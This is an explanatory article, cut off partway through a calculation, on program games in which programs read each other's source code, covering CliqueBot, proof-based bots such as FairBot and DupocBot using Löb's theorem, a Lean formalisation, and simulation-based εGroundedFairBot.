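# Games between programs that read each other's source code, and how learning theory could pick good behaviour in them

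## What is a game between programs that read each other?

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that chooses a move on the player's behalf. Each program receives the other program's source code as input, so its move can depend on what that code contains. Game theorists have studied such games since the 1980s, at first to clarify an old puzzle about rational choice, and the field is also called open-source game theory. Its founding result concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of rational players reaching an outcome that is worse for both than cooperation. When the players submit programs, both can end up cooperating, and neither gains by switching to a different program.

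Caspar Oesterheld, who researches AI safety at Carnegie Mellon University, tells Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that most game theorists may have overlooked the subject because humans cannot read each other's source code. He argues that the model fits a world in which people delegate decisions to AI systems. A charity, for instance, could let an AI system decide how much to donate and where, and publish the system's code. The model fits institutions more loosely. A government's constitution, or a declared policy of never negotiating with terrorists, works a little like code that other governments can read. The model fits badly where interests are close to strictly opposed. For example, trading firms already compete through algorithms, but they keep them secret.

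### The ordinary game underneath

Game theorists describe a one-off encounter by its normal form, which lists the players, the strategies available to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of strategies. A player may also use a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each strategy, and is then judged ​by its expected payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. An equilibrium need not be efficient. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, there is only one equilibrium, and both players would be better off with a different outcome.

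| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row's payoff comes first in each cell. By convention, T is the temptation to defect (5), R the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S the sucker's payoff (0). Any numbers with T > R > P > S and R > (S + T)/2 make a Prisoner's Dilemma, as Grim (1997) notes. The second condition means that players who meet repeatedly cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. It holds here because 3 exceeds 2.5.

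Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, lists three arguments for defecting. First, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Second, defection has the better worst case, a payoff of 1 rather than 0. Third, defection dominates cooperation, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects). Howard thinks the third argument is the strongest.

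Howard traces an opposing argument to Anatol Rapoport in 1966. According to this argument, two perfectly rational players in the same position must reach the same conclusion, so the only possible results are 3 each and 1 each, and a rational player cooperates. Whether the argument works depends on one's view of free will and of whether one person's choice can necessitate another's. Howard avoided these questions by replacing the rational players with computer programs. Instead of assuming that each player knows the other to be rational, he assumed that each program can read the other's code.

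### The program game and its equilibria

Take any normal-form game as the base game. Two players each pick a program, p₁ and p₂, from a set of permitted programs. Program p₁ runs with the text of p₂ as its input and outputs an action in the base game, or a probability for each action; p₂ does the same with the text of p₁. Player i then receives the base-game payoff

uᵢ( p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁) ).

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses this two-player definition for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines the game for any number of players. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs (p₁, p₂) such that neither player could earn more by switching to another program while the other player's program stays the same. It is a Nash equilibrium in which players choose programs instead of moves.

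In this definition, the players are whoever submits the programs. The players compare payoffs, but their programs need not compute them. A program can be a single line that outputs "defect". It can also cooperate exactly when the fifth character of the opponent's code is an "a", an example Oesterheld gave Filan of something that the rules allow but nobody has a reason to do.

The strongest argument for defecting in the base game is that defection dominates cooperation. That argument does not carry over to the program game, where no program dominates all others, because the opponent's move can depend on which program one submits. For example, an opponent could submit a program that cooperates with the exact text of one program that always defects, and defects against every other text. Against that opponent, the constant defector earns 5 and every other program earns at most 1. Such an opponent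 is strange, but the rules allow it, just as they allow opponents that cooperate only with some other text.

The model makes two assumptions. The first is that the code each player shows is the code that runs. Otherwise, reading would be worthless, because a player could show a program that cooperates, run one that defects, and collect a payoff of 5 from anyone who trusted the program shown. In Tennenholtz's version, a shared computer receives all the programs and runs them, which guarantees that the shown code is the code that runs. Between real parties, some person or mechanism has to confirm this.

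The model also assumes that both programs halt. Howard noticed that if each program simply runs the other's code to find out what it will do, neither ever finishes. Programs can simulate each other and still finish, but this takes some care, so he gave every program a time limit. Tennenholtz instead requires each program to reach an action whatever the other programs are, and he writes his examples in a small language without loops, where this is easy to check. He gives a heavily negative payoff to any player who submits a faulty program. Oesterheld allows programs that might run forever, and assigns them a default move such as defection.

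### CliqueBot

Three programs are enough to see how the game works. CooperateBot outputs "cooperate" whatever code it receives, and DefectBot outputs "defect". The remaining program compares texts:

```
if the opponent's code is identical to my code:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the name CliqueBot for a program that cooperates only with its clique, the programs identical to itself.

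Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. Each copy compares the two texts, finds them equal and cooperates, so each player gets 3. If player 2 submits DefectBot instead, player 1's CliqueBot finds a different text and defects. DefectBot always defects, so both players get 1, and player 2 has lost 2 points by switching. No other program would do better, because CliqueBot defects against every program whose text differs from its own, and a player facing a defector can get at most 1. This proves that (CliqueBot, CliqueBot) is a program equilibrium. It also follows that CliqueBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, a property that Barasz and colleagues call being unexploitable.

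The payoffs to the player who submits the program on the left are these:

| | against CliqueBot | against DefectBot | against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| **DefectBot** | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **CooperateBot** | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Two DefectBots are in equilibrium as well, because no program earns more than 1 against DefectBot. CliqueBot and DefectBot are not in equilibrium, because the player with DefectBot could raise their payoff from 1 to 3 by switching to CliqueBot.

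Howard imagined a tournament among ten programs, five that always defect and five copies of the self-recognising program, which he called MIRROR. Every program plays each of the others once. With the payoffs in the first table, a defector earns 1 from each game, for a total of 9, while a MIRROR earns 3 from each of the four other copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 17. Howard's own payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, which gave a MIRROR 13 and a defector 9. Once MIRROR fills the whole population, a small group of newcomers running any other program does badly and dies out.

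Two players who submit copies of the same program still face a dilemma, even if the copies are considered one individual, because the players have separate payoffs and each is free to submit something else. The method also doesn't require identical programs. Howard points out that somebody could write two different programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other, while each defects against copies of itself.

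### How a program can refer to its own code

CliqueBot needs its own source code to compare with its opponent's, but it cannot store a complete copy of itself because it would then have to be longer than itself. Tennenholtz avoids this problem by giving his language a term, MYPROGRAM, that stands for the text of whatever program it occurs in. Oesterheld also lets programs look up their own text, but notes that all the same results hold without this feature. A program can instead reproduce its own source code, as programs called quines do.

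Howard explains the trick in plain English. The algorithm consists of some instructions followed by a copy of those instructions in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the first part of any incoming text matches the words in the quotation marks, and that the rest is those same words again, in quotation marks. Only the whole algorithm, instructions and quotation together, passes. The algorithm doesn't have to contain a copy of its whole text, because the quotation copies only the instructions and the check uses it twice.

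His appendix does the same in 37 lines of BASIC. The program has 18 working lines, 18 lines of data that repeat them, and a final END. It goes through the stored lines twice, comparing the opponent's code first with the lines as they stand and then with the same lines preceded by the word DATA.

A theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938 guarantees that a program can use its own source code in its computation (Moschovakis, *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*). For any computable procedure f(t, x) that takes a text t and an input x, there is a program with text e that computes f(e, x) on every input x. If x is the opponent's source code and f(t, x) is "cooperate if x equals t, otherwise defect", that program is CliqueBot.

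Several people found this program independently. Just before his paper went to print, Howard discovered that Preston McAfee had the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. He credits the underlying idea to the economist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their code numbers written on their foreheads. Barasz and colleagues note that Binmore still thought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was irrational. Ariel Rubinstein presented the program again in his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, as did Tennenholtz in 2004, who coined the term "program equilibrium". Tennenholtz drew on John von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of a computer for the idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

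### The folk theorem

The comparison of texts works far beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma, as Tennenholtz showed with a general theorem. It needs the idea of a threat point. Player i's threat point vᵢ is the lowest expected payoff to which the others can hold player i, given that player i responds as well as possible:

vᵢ = min over the others' mixed strategies of ( max over i's strategies of uᵢ ).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat point is 1 for both players, because the worst the opponent can do is defect, and the best response to that is to defect too. A set of payoffs, one for each player, is individually rational if every player gets at least the threat point, and feasible if some combination of mixed strategies produces it. The players randomise independently in Tennenholtz's version, so the average of two feasible sets of payoffs is not always feasible.

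The theorem is that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones. To prove that any such payoffs are attainable, we take a combination of strategies that yields them, called the target, and write one program that contains each player's part in the target and, for each player, the strategies the others would use to hold that player down to the threat point. The program compares every other player's text with its own. If all the texts match, it plays its own part in the target. If player j's text differs, it plays its part in punishing j. Each copy is told which player it is playing for, so identical texts can play different parts. When everybody submits this program, they all play the target. When player j alone submits something else, the others punish j, who then gets at most vⱼ, which is no more than j's payoff from the target.

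Conversely, no equilibrium of a two-player game gives player i less than vᵢ. Player i can always submit a program that ignores its input and plays the mixed strategy with the best guaranteed payoff. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, that guaranteed payoff equals vᵢ.

The name comes from the folk theorems for repeated games, which allow the same wide range of payoffs. In a repeated game, players can punish a deviation in later rounds, whereas a program that reads its opponent's code can retaliate in a game with only one round. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, later obtained all feasible and individually rational payoffs of two-person games from simple conditional commitments, which players may make or decline to make. A shop's promise to match any competitor's price is one such commitment. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a working paper on the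 same theme, cites research in which such promises make the monopoly price the dominant choice for every seller. This outcome is efficient for the sellers, but the game does not include their customers as players.

### Too many equilibria

The theorem allows mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it also allows very unequal outcomes. Oesterheld gives Filan the example of one player who always cooperates while the other cooperates 60% of the time. At the payoffs in the first table, the 60% cooperator expects 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8, and the full cooperator expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The full cooperator has no reason to switch programs, because any other program would trigger punishment and bring at most 1. The exploiting player could cooperate as rarely as one time in three, which would give it an expected 4.33 and the full cooperator 1, before the full cooperator would no longer lose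 by switching.

Requiring Pareto efficiency does not rule out these lopsided outcomes, since any move from them towards 3 each would leave the favoured player worse off. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, as are many outcomes in between. We can therefore predict little from program equilibrium beyond each player getting at least 1, and we need a further principle to select one equilibrium.

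With so many equilibria, the players can also fail to coordinate. Suppose player 1 submits the program for the 60% arrangement and player 2 submits the one for full cooperation. Each program belongs to an equilibrium that gives both players more than 1, but because the texts differ, each program treats the other as a deviator and both players get 1.

### One added space

Players who want the same outcome can still fail to reach it. Suppose both submit CliqueBot, but player 2's file has an extra space at the end of a line. A human reader would call the programs the same, but each program detects a difference and defects, so the payoffs fall from 3 each to 1 each. In Oesterheld's variant, one player swaps the branches and writes "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate". Howard had already noticed that stray spaces would split a population of cooperators into types that cooperate among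 themselves and defect against everyone else, and he remarked that this is familiar in the real world. Barasz and colleagues compare the result to a war between incompatible cliques, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe the equilibria in Tennenholtz's proof as very brittle.

How much this matters depends on whether the players can talk first. If they can, one player can send the other a program and ask them to submit an identical copy. If they write their programs separately, perhaps years apart, and the programs do more than play one Prisoner's Dilemma, an exact match is close to impossible.

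The obvious fixes help only a little. A program could carry a list of acceptable source code, but someone would have to choose the list in advance and make sure that every program on it would cooperate in return.

A looser test, such as looking for an agreed phrase in the opponent's code, is easier to fool. Howard compares it to the green-beard effect in biology, in which a gene gives its carriers a visible label and a disposition to help others with that label. Mutants that have the label without the disposition can exploit the rest. CliqueBot is safe from such mutants because its label is its entire text. In the conversation with Filan, Oesterheld recalls an early programming tournament, held around 2014, in which many entries searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained the words and defected anyway.

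Howard proposed comparing only the subroutine that the other program uses in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so that two programs could cooperate even if the rest of their code differed. But a program can include the right subroutine and never call it. The test would have to establish which part of the opponent's code will decide the move. Comparing the source text does not show this, because it depends on what the code does when it runs.

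## How can a program prove what its opponent will do?

A program can try to prove a statement about its opponent's output and then act on the proof. An extra space in the opponent's code is enough to make CliqueBot defect, but it does not change what can be proved about the opponent's move.

To prove what its opponent will do, a program needs a formal system, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check every step of a proof. The usual choice is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. PA can express only statements about numbers, but programs and proofs are finite texts, so a coding scheme can give each one its own number. "Program X cooperates when it reads program Y" and "There is a proof in PA that X cooperates when it reads Y" can then both be written as statements about numbers.

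### FairBot and the apparent circle

Barasz and colleagues study a program that they call FairBot:

```
if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

FairBot refers to itself by the same trick as CliqueBot. It cooperates with CooperateBot, since a proof that CooperateBot cooperates is easy to find. It defects against DefectBot if PA is sound, meaning that PA proves only true statements. Soundness also makes FairBot unexploitable, because FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates.

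The outcome is harder to see when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other cooperates, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Most people expect defection, because they think each program would have to prove that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on without end. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists this question about a FairBot with a limited search. At first, all of them either answered wrongly or gave an invalid argument for the right answer. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report similar results from talks to around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, about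 95% predicted defection.

The two FairBots cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Write ⊢ φ for "PA proves φ", and □φ for the arithmetical sentence "there is a proof of φ in PA". Löb's theorem is then:

if ⊢ (□φ → φ), then ⊢ φ.

In words, if PA can prove that φ would be true if it were provable, then PA can prove φ itself. This is surprising because anyone who trusts PA believes □φ → φ for every φ. Critch gives the example of the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If PA could prove that the hypothesis is true if PA proves it, then PA would also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. A sound system can therefore prove that its own proofs of φ are correct only if it can also prove φ.

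FairBot satisfies the theorem's premise because a proof that it will cooperate leads it to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues derive the result for two separately written versions, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂, so it doesn't require the programs to be identical. Let A be the statement that FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂, and B the statement that FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁.

1. From the code of the two programs, PA proves □A → B and □B → A.
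2. So PA proves (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B, so PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together, PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

Both programs therefore find the proofs they need and cooperate. The same derivation does not work for mutual defection, because FairBot defects only when it lacks a proof of cooperation, never because it has found a proof of defection.

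The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the endless regress by replacing the infinite chain of proofs about proofs with one self-referring sentence, Ψ, which PA proves equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then φ". Suppose that Ψ is provable. Then PA can prove "if Ψ is provable, then φ", and it can also prove that Ψ is provable, by checking the proof of Ψ. Together these give a proof of φ, and by the premise of the theorem φ is then true. PA has therefore proved that if Ψ is provable, then φ. This statement is equivalent to Ψ, so PA has also proved Ψ, and φ follows.

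Critch and colleagues find this explanation unsatisfying, since Ψ has no obvious meaning in terms of the programs. The first of their paper's ten open problems is whether a proof that refers directly to itself could replace it. They describe what such an argument might look like between two companies that have inspected each other's policies and staff. Each company will cooperate once it concludes that the other will. The companies sign a document predicting, based on the inspection records, that both will cooperate. The document imposes no penalties, but each company can read it, conclude that the other will cooperate, and therefore cooperate too, which makes the prediction true.

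### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 3 from CooperateBot, although it could defect and get 5. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take the 5 without losing FairBot's other advantages. PrudentBot cooperates only if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with everyone, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and another PrudentBot each pass both tests, so PrudentBot cooperates with them while remaining unexploitable.

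The stronger system is necessary because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when it finds no proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates. To show that FairBot defects, one must therefore show that no such proof exists. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency (unless it is inconsistent), but PA+1 includes the consistency of PA as an axiom. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would no longer cooperate with itself.

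Barasz and colleagues consider programs whose moves depend only on what they can prove about the opponent's behaviour. They show that if such a program looks only at how the opponent treats it, it can reach mutual cooperation with FairBot only if it also cooperates with CooperateBot. To cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot, it must therefore also test how the opponent treats a third program.

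### DupocBot and a limit on proof length

As defined so far, FairBot is not something that a computer could run. When no proof exists, a search through all possible proofs never ends. Barasz and colleagues get around this by treating their agents as logical formulas, and expect versions with limited searches to behave in the same way. Critch's 2016 paper supplies the theorem that such a version of FairBot needs. The program has since acquired the name DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

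```
DupocBot(k):
    search every text of at most k characters for a proof
    that the opponent cooperates with DupocBot(k)
    if there is one: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

The limit k affects the result even against simple opponents. With k = 10, DupocBot defects against CooperateBot because ten characters are too few for any proof that CooperateBot cooperates. With k = 1 billion, it has room for the proof and cooperates.

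To state the bounded theorem, write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof of at most n characters". The system also has to reason about its own proofs, which takes space. Let E(n) be a bound on this cost, so that whenever φ has a proof of n characters, the system can prove that fact in at most E(n) characters. Now take a statement p(k) about a number k, and a computable function f. Critch's parametric bounded Löb theorem is:

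if ⊢ for all k, □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k),

then there is a threshold K such that ⊢ for all k > K, p(k),

provided that f(k) grows faster than E(c · log k) for every constant c. Critch expects E to be roughly proportional to n in practical proof systems. The condition then requires only that f(k) eventually exceed every multiple of log k.

The logarithm appears because writing the number k takes about log k digits. The proof follows the earlier one, with a length limit at each step. Its self-referring sentence is now ψ(k), equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". The limit g(k) grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). If ψ(k) has a proof within that limit, then for large k the system can turn it into a proof of p(k) of at most f(k) characters, and by the premise p(k) is true. This argument gives one general proof, of fixed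 length, that ψ(k) holds for all large k. Applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters, so the resulting proof of ψ(k) has at most g(k) characters, and p(k) follows.

Let p(k) be the statement that DupocBot(k) cooperates with a copy of itself, and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the program finds it and cooperates, so □ₖ p(k) → p(k) holds for every k, and the system can prove this from the code. Since k grows faster than any multiple of log k, the theorem applies, and two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate for every k above some threshold.

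The theorem does not give the size of the threshold. Critch and colleagues' open problems include finding a systematic way to calculate the proof lengths and writing a program that reports how large k has to be in a given encounter.

### Why this is not yet a time limit

DupocBot always halts, but it may take impossibly long. Critch and colleagues' example search, written in Python, tries every string made from a set of 100 printable characters. There are 100ᵏ strings of length k, so each extra character makes the search about 100 times longer. Ten characters are too few even to prove that DefectBot defects, but there are 10²⁰ strings of that length, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to try them all.

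Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both programs first try the proof that they both cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. Real theorem provers use heuristics to find promising proofs early, and Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DupocBots built this way could cooperate on an ordinary computer. They list building such bots as another open problem.

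Checking candidate proofs in a good order helps only if there is a proof to find. Against an opponent that defects, DupocBot must rule out every candidate proof of cooperation up to length k before it can defect. It could stop sooner if it found a proof that the opponent defects, but for some opponents neither cooperation nor defection can be proved within that length. A practical program would therefore also need a time limit, which the theorem does not cover.

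### CupodBot, and what happens when it meets DupocBot

CupodBot(k), for "cooperate unless proof of defection", swaps cooperation and defection. It searches for a proof of at most k characters that the opponent defects against it, and defects if it finds one. Otherwise it cooperates. It never exploits its opponent, because it defects only when the opponent provably does.

For large k, two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems nicer than DupocBot. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so the bounded Löb theorem applies just as it did to cooperation. Critch and colleagues warn that when institutions open their inner workings to each other, both could start to defect if they had cooperated only because neither understood the other well enough to predict defection. They suggest that institutions about to open up in this way first adopt policies more like DupocBot's.

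The two results leave open what DupocBot(k) does against CupodBot(k). Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. Löb's theorem does not obviously help, because neither program would make a statement true by finding a proof of it. CupodBot cooperates only if its search fails, so to cooperate, DupocBot would need a proof that CupodBot's search fails.

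If the two programs were perfect mirror images, they would make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it would defect and its opponent would cooperate. But Critch and colleagues point out that the symmetry is imperfect, because exchanging the letters C and D in the programs' code does not exchange them inside the proof checker. If the proof system happened to represent cooperation by 0 and defection by 1, for example, a proof about one move could be shorter than the matching proof about the other.

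*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem with a proof system, S, that treats the two moves alike. S is Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each move. A new axiom states that one of the symbols equals 0 and the other equals 1, but not which is which. S also contains this axiom with the symbols exchanged, so exchanging them throughout any proof in S gives another valid proof of the same length.

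A further difficulty is that proofs refer to programs by number, and exchanging the symbols leaves an ordinary number unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give every program a name that contains the symbols, chosen so that the exchange turns the name of DupocBot(k) into the name of CupodBot(k). The argument then runs as follows:

1. Exchange C and D everywhere in a program, including in the statement it tries to prove. The new program's search succeeds exactly when the old one's does, because the proofs correspond one to one and have equal lengths.
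2. So exchanging C and D in both programs of an encounter reverses both moves.
3. Suppose that DupocBot plays a and CupodBot plays b. The exchange turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot. By step 2, the new CupodBot plays the opposite of a. But this is the same pair of programs as before, so CupodBot still plays b, and b must be the opposite of a.
4. DupocBot cannot be the one that cooperates, because it is unexploitable. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

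With the payoffs used here, DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0 for every k, which means both searches fail. CupodBot does cooperate and DupocBot does defect, but neither fact has a proof of at most k symbols.

The result confirms the conjecture only for S, whereas Critch and colleagues had asked about any proof system that meets a few efficiency conditions. The argument does not cover systems in which swapping the moves can change the length of a proof.

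### What Lean has checked

Duclaux and colleagues also wrote out the theory in Lean 4, a language for mathematical proofs in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. They did this because it is easy to make mistakes in arguments of this kind by hand, and they found one such mistake in the 2022 paper.

The error concerns DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues had stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but it defects against every opponent once k is large enough. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. Then "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is provable, because its first half is false, and so DIMCID defects. Since a short proof of defection would guarantee defection, the bounded Löb theorem implies that DIMCID does defect. DupocBot therefore defects against DIMCID too, which settles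 another of the ten open problems.

The Lean version is about 159,000 lines long. Language-model agents based on Anthropic's Claude wrote most of it, and the human authors designed the definitions and theorems. Lean's kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it, but it cannot check whether the definitions mean what the authors intend. Readers still have to judge ten basic definitions themselves and trust an existing Lean library of mathematical logic. The kernel checks proofs about how the programs would behave, but it does not run them against each other because their searches would take too long.

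About 96,000 of the lines deal with the overhead of reasoning about one's own proofs, the function E above. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this overhead is proportional to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for S, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that it is enough for the theorem. This bound does not suggest that the threshold for cooperation is low, because k overtakes the sixteenth power of its binary logarithm only at about 3 × 10³². The true threshold could be far lower, but the proof gives no figure.

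### Results that depend on an open question

The Lean proofs cover twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program against itself. They settle the outcome for 69 pairs. For each of the other nine, Lean has checked only a conditional result, which gives one outcome if a certain proof fits within k symbols and another if it does not.

In all nine cases, one program has to prove that another program's search fails. Such a proof can be longer than the search limit. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it defects against itself, and cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, so the proof system would have proved something false, which a sound system can't do. The program therefore finds no proof and defects, so the statement that it defects is true but has no proof of at most k symbols.

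How long these proofs must be in general depends on how many symbols S needs to prove a limited form of its own consistency. For any particular n, S can prove that it is consistent up to n, meaning that no proof of at most n symbols leads to a contradiction. This takes at least n^ε symbols for some ε greater than zero, but Duclaux and colleagues know of no result on whether about n symbols are enough. In each of the nine cases, if the required proof fitted within k symbols, S could prove its own consistency up to roughly k in roughly k symbols.

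The same question affects PrudentBot. Critch and colleagues asked whether a version with a limited search exists. Duclaux and colleagues define one simply by using the same limit k for both of its tests. For large k it still exploits CooperateBot. But a program such as DupocBot defects against DefectBot only because its search fails, and PrudentBot has to prove that the search fails. The original PrudentBot could use PA+1 for this, but the bounded version has to fit the proof into k symbols of S, and it is not known whether it can.

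The table shows where four of the open problems from 2022 stand in S.

| Open problem | Result for large k |
|---|---|
| DupocBot against CupodBot | DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates (for every k) |
| DupocBot against DIMCID | Both defect |
| CupodBot against CIMCIC, which cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies the opponent's | Unsettled: both cooperate, both defect, or only CupodBot cooperates |
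| A bounded PrudentBot | Exists, but two copies may either cooperate or defect |

### How different can the two programs be?

Two DupocBots with a large enough k form a program equilibrium. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so no program can get more than 3 against it, and another DupocBot gets 3.

Critch proves that a much wider range of programs can cooperate. He calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever there is a proof, within its search limit, that its opponent cooperates. The limit has to grow somewhat faster than in proportion to the length of the opponent's code. Any two fair programs cooperate with each other if their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. Programs can also cooperate when they use different tests, as DupocBot and CIMCIC do.

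The programs can use different proof systems, but Barasz and colleagues require the systems to share a core in which Löb's theorem holds. Each program's system must prove everything the core proves, and the core must be able to prove that it does. A FairBot that uses PA+1 can then cooperate with one that uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, although the two systems contradict each other. But the FairBot with the false axiom can be exploited, because its system can prove that an opponent cooperates when the opponent actually defects.

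Researchers have worked out the method mainly for games with two moves. Critch and colleagues describe a Prisoner's Dilemma with a third move, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. A sensible program might try to prove mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, and encroach only if both attempts fail. The second attempt matters only when the first has failed, and Critch and colleagues do not see how to apply the bounded Löb theorem to the second attempt. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who in 2019 proposed judging programs in these games by their guarantees as learners, has a more basic objection. She sees little justification for building agents around proofs about their opponents.

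DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. If the opponent cooperates but its code is too complicated for a short proof of this, DupocBot defects and gets 5, while the opponent gets 0. Critch and colleagues welcome this as an incentive to write code whose cooperation is easy to verify. But DupocBot can also lose when its opponent requires a proof too. If one of the two proofs is too long, both programs defect and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each they would have got if both proofs had been short enough.

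## How can two programs simulate each other and still finish?

A program that wants to know its opponent's move can also run the opponent's code and see what comes out. This requires no understanding of the code, so it works even on programs that are too complicated for a short proof, such as large neural networks. The obvious version copies the result:

```
run the opponent's program on my code
play the same move
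```

This program cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. But Howard noticed that two copies of it run each other in an endless loop, so neither ever plays a move.

The loop arises only because both players submit such a program. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that copying works well if player 1 must submit first and player 2 can respond. Player 2 then knows that cooperating will bring 3 and defecting 1, so player 2 submits a program that simply cooperates.

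### A small chance of cooperating outright

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, breaks the loop by having the program sometimes cooperate without looking at its opponent:

```
εGroundedFairBot:
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run the opponent's program on εGroundedFairBot's code
        play the same move
```

When two copies meet, each run has a chance ε, called the grounding probability, of ending the chain of simulations. The chance that the chain goes on for at least k simulations is (1 − ε)ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as k grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move of the program it simulated, so both players always cooperate.

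The chain contains exactly k simulations with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ ε, so the average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε. Counting the program at the top, the average number of runs is 1/ε. With ε = 0.05, each player's program leads to an average of 20 runs: its own and 19 simulations.

Oesterheld compares εGroundedFairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Cooperating outright corresponds to the first round, and each simulation corresponds to going back one round. He extends this to other two-player games, where any strategy for the repeated game that depends only on the opponent's last move can become a program for the one-shot game. The program also has the strategy's weaknesses. εGroundedFairBot loses to DefectBot with probability ε, just as tit for tat loses the first round to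 a constant defector.

Filan objected that long chains are wasteful, because a smaller ε means more simulations that all lead to the same answer. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler could detect the pattern. It could draw the length of the chain at random without running it, or detect that copying never changes the answer and make the program cooperate at once.

### How small does ε have to be?

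If ε is too large, the opponent can profit from defecting because εGroundedFairBot so often cooperates without checking. To find how large ε can be, suppose player 1 submits εGroundedFairBot and player 2 submits a program that defects against it with probability q. Player 2's program receives the same input in the real game as in player 1's simulation, so q is the same in both. The two runs use separate random numbers, which makes their results independent.

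Player 1's program defects only if it runs a simulation and sees a defection. The probability of this is d = (1 − ε)q. Player 2's expected payoff is then

3(1 − q)(1 − d) + 5q(1 − d) + 0·(1 − q)d + 1·qd = 3 + 2q − 3d − qd.

Substituting for d gives

3 + q[3ε − 1 − (1 − ε)q].

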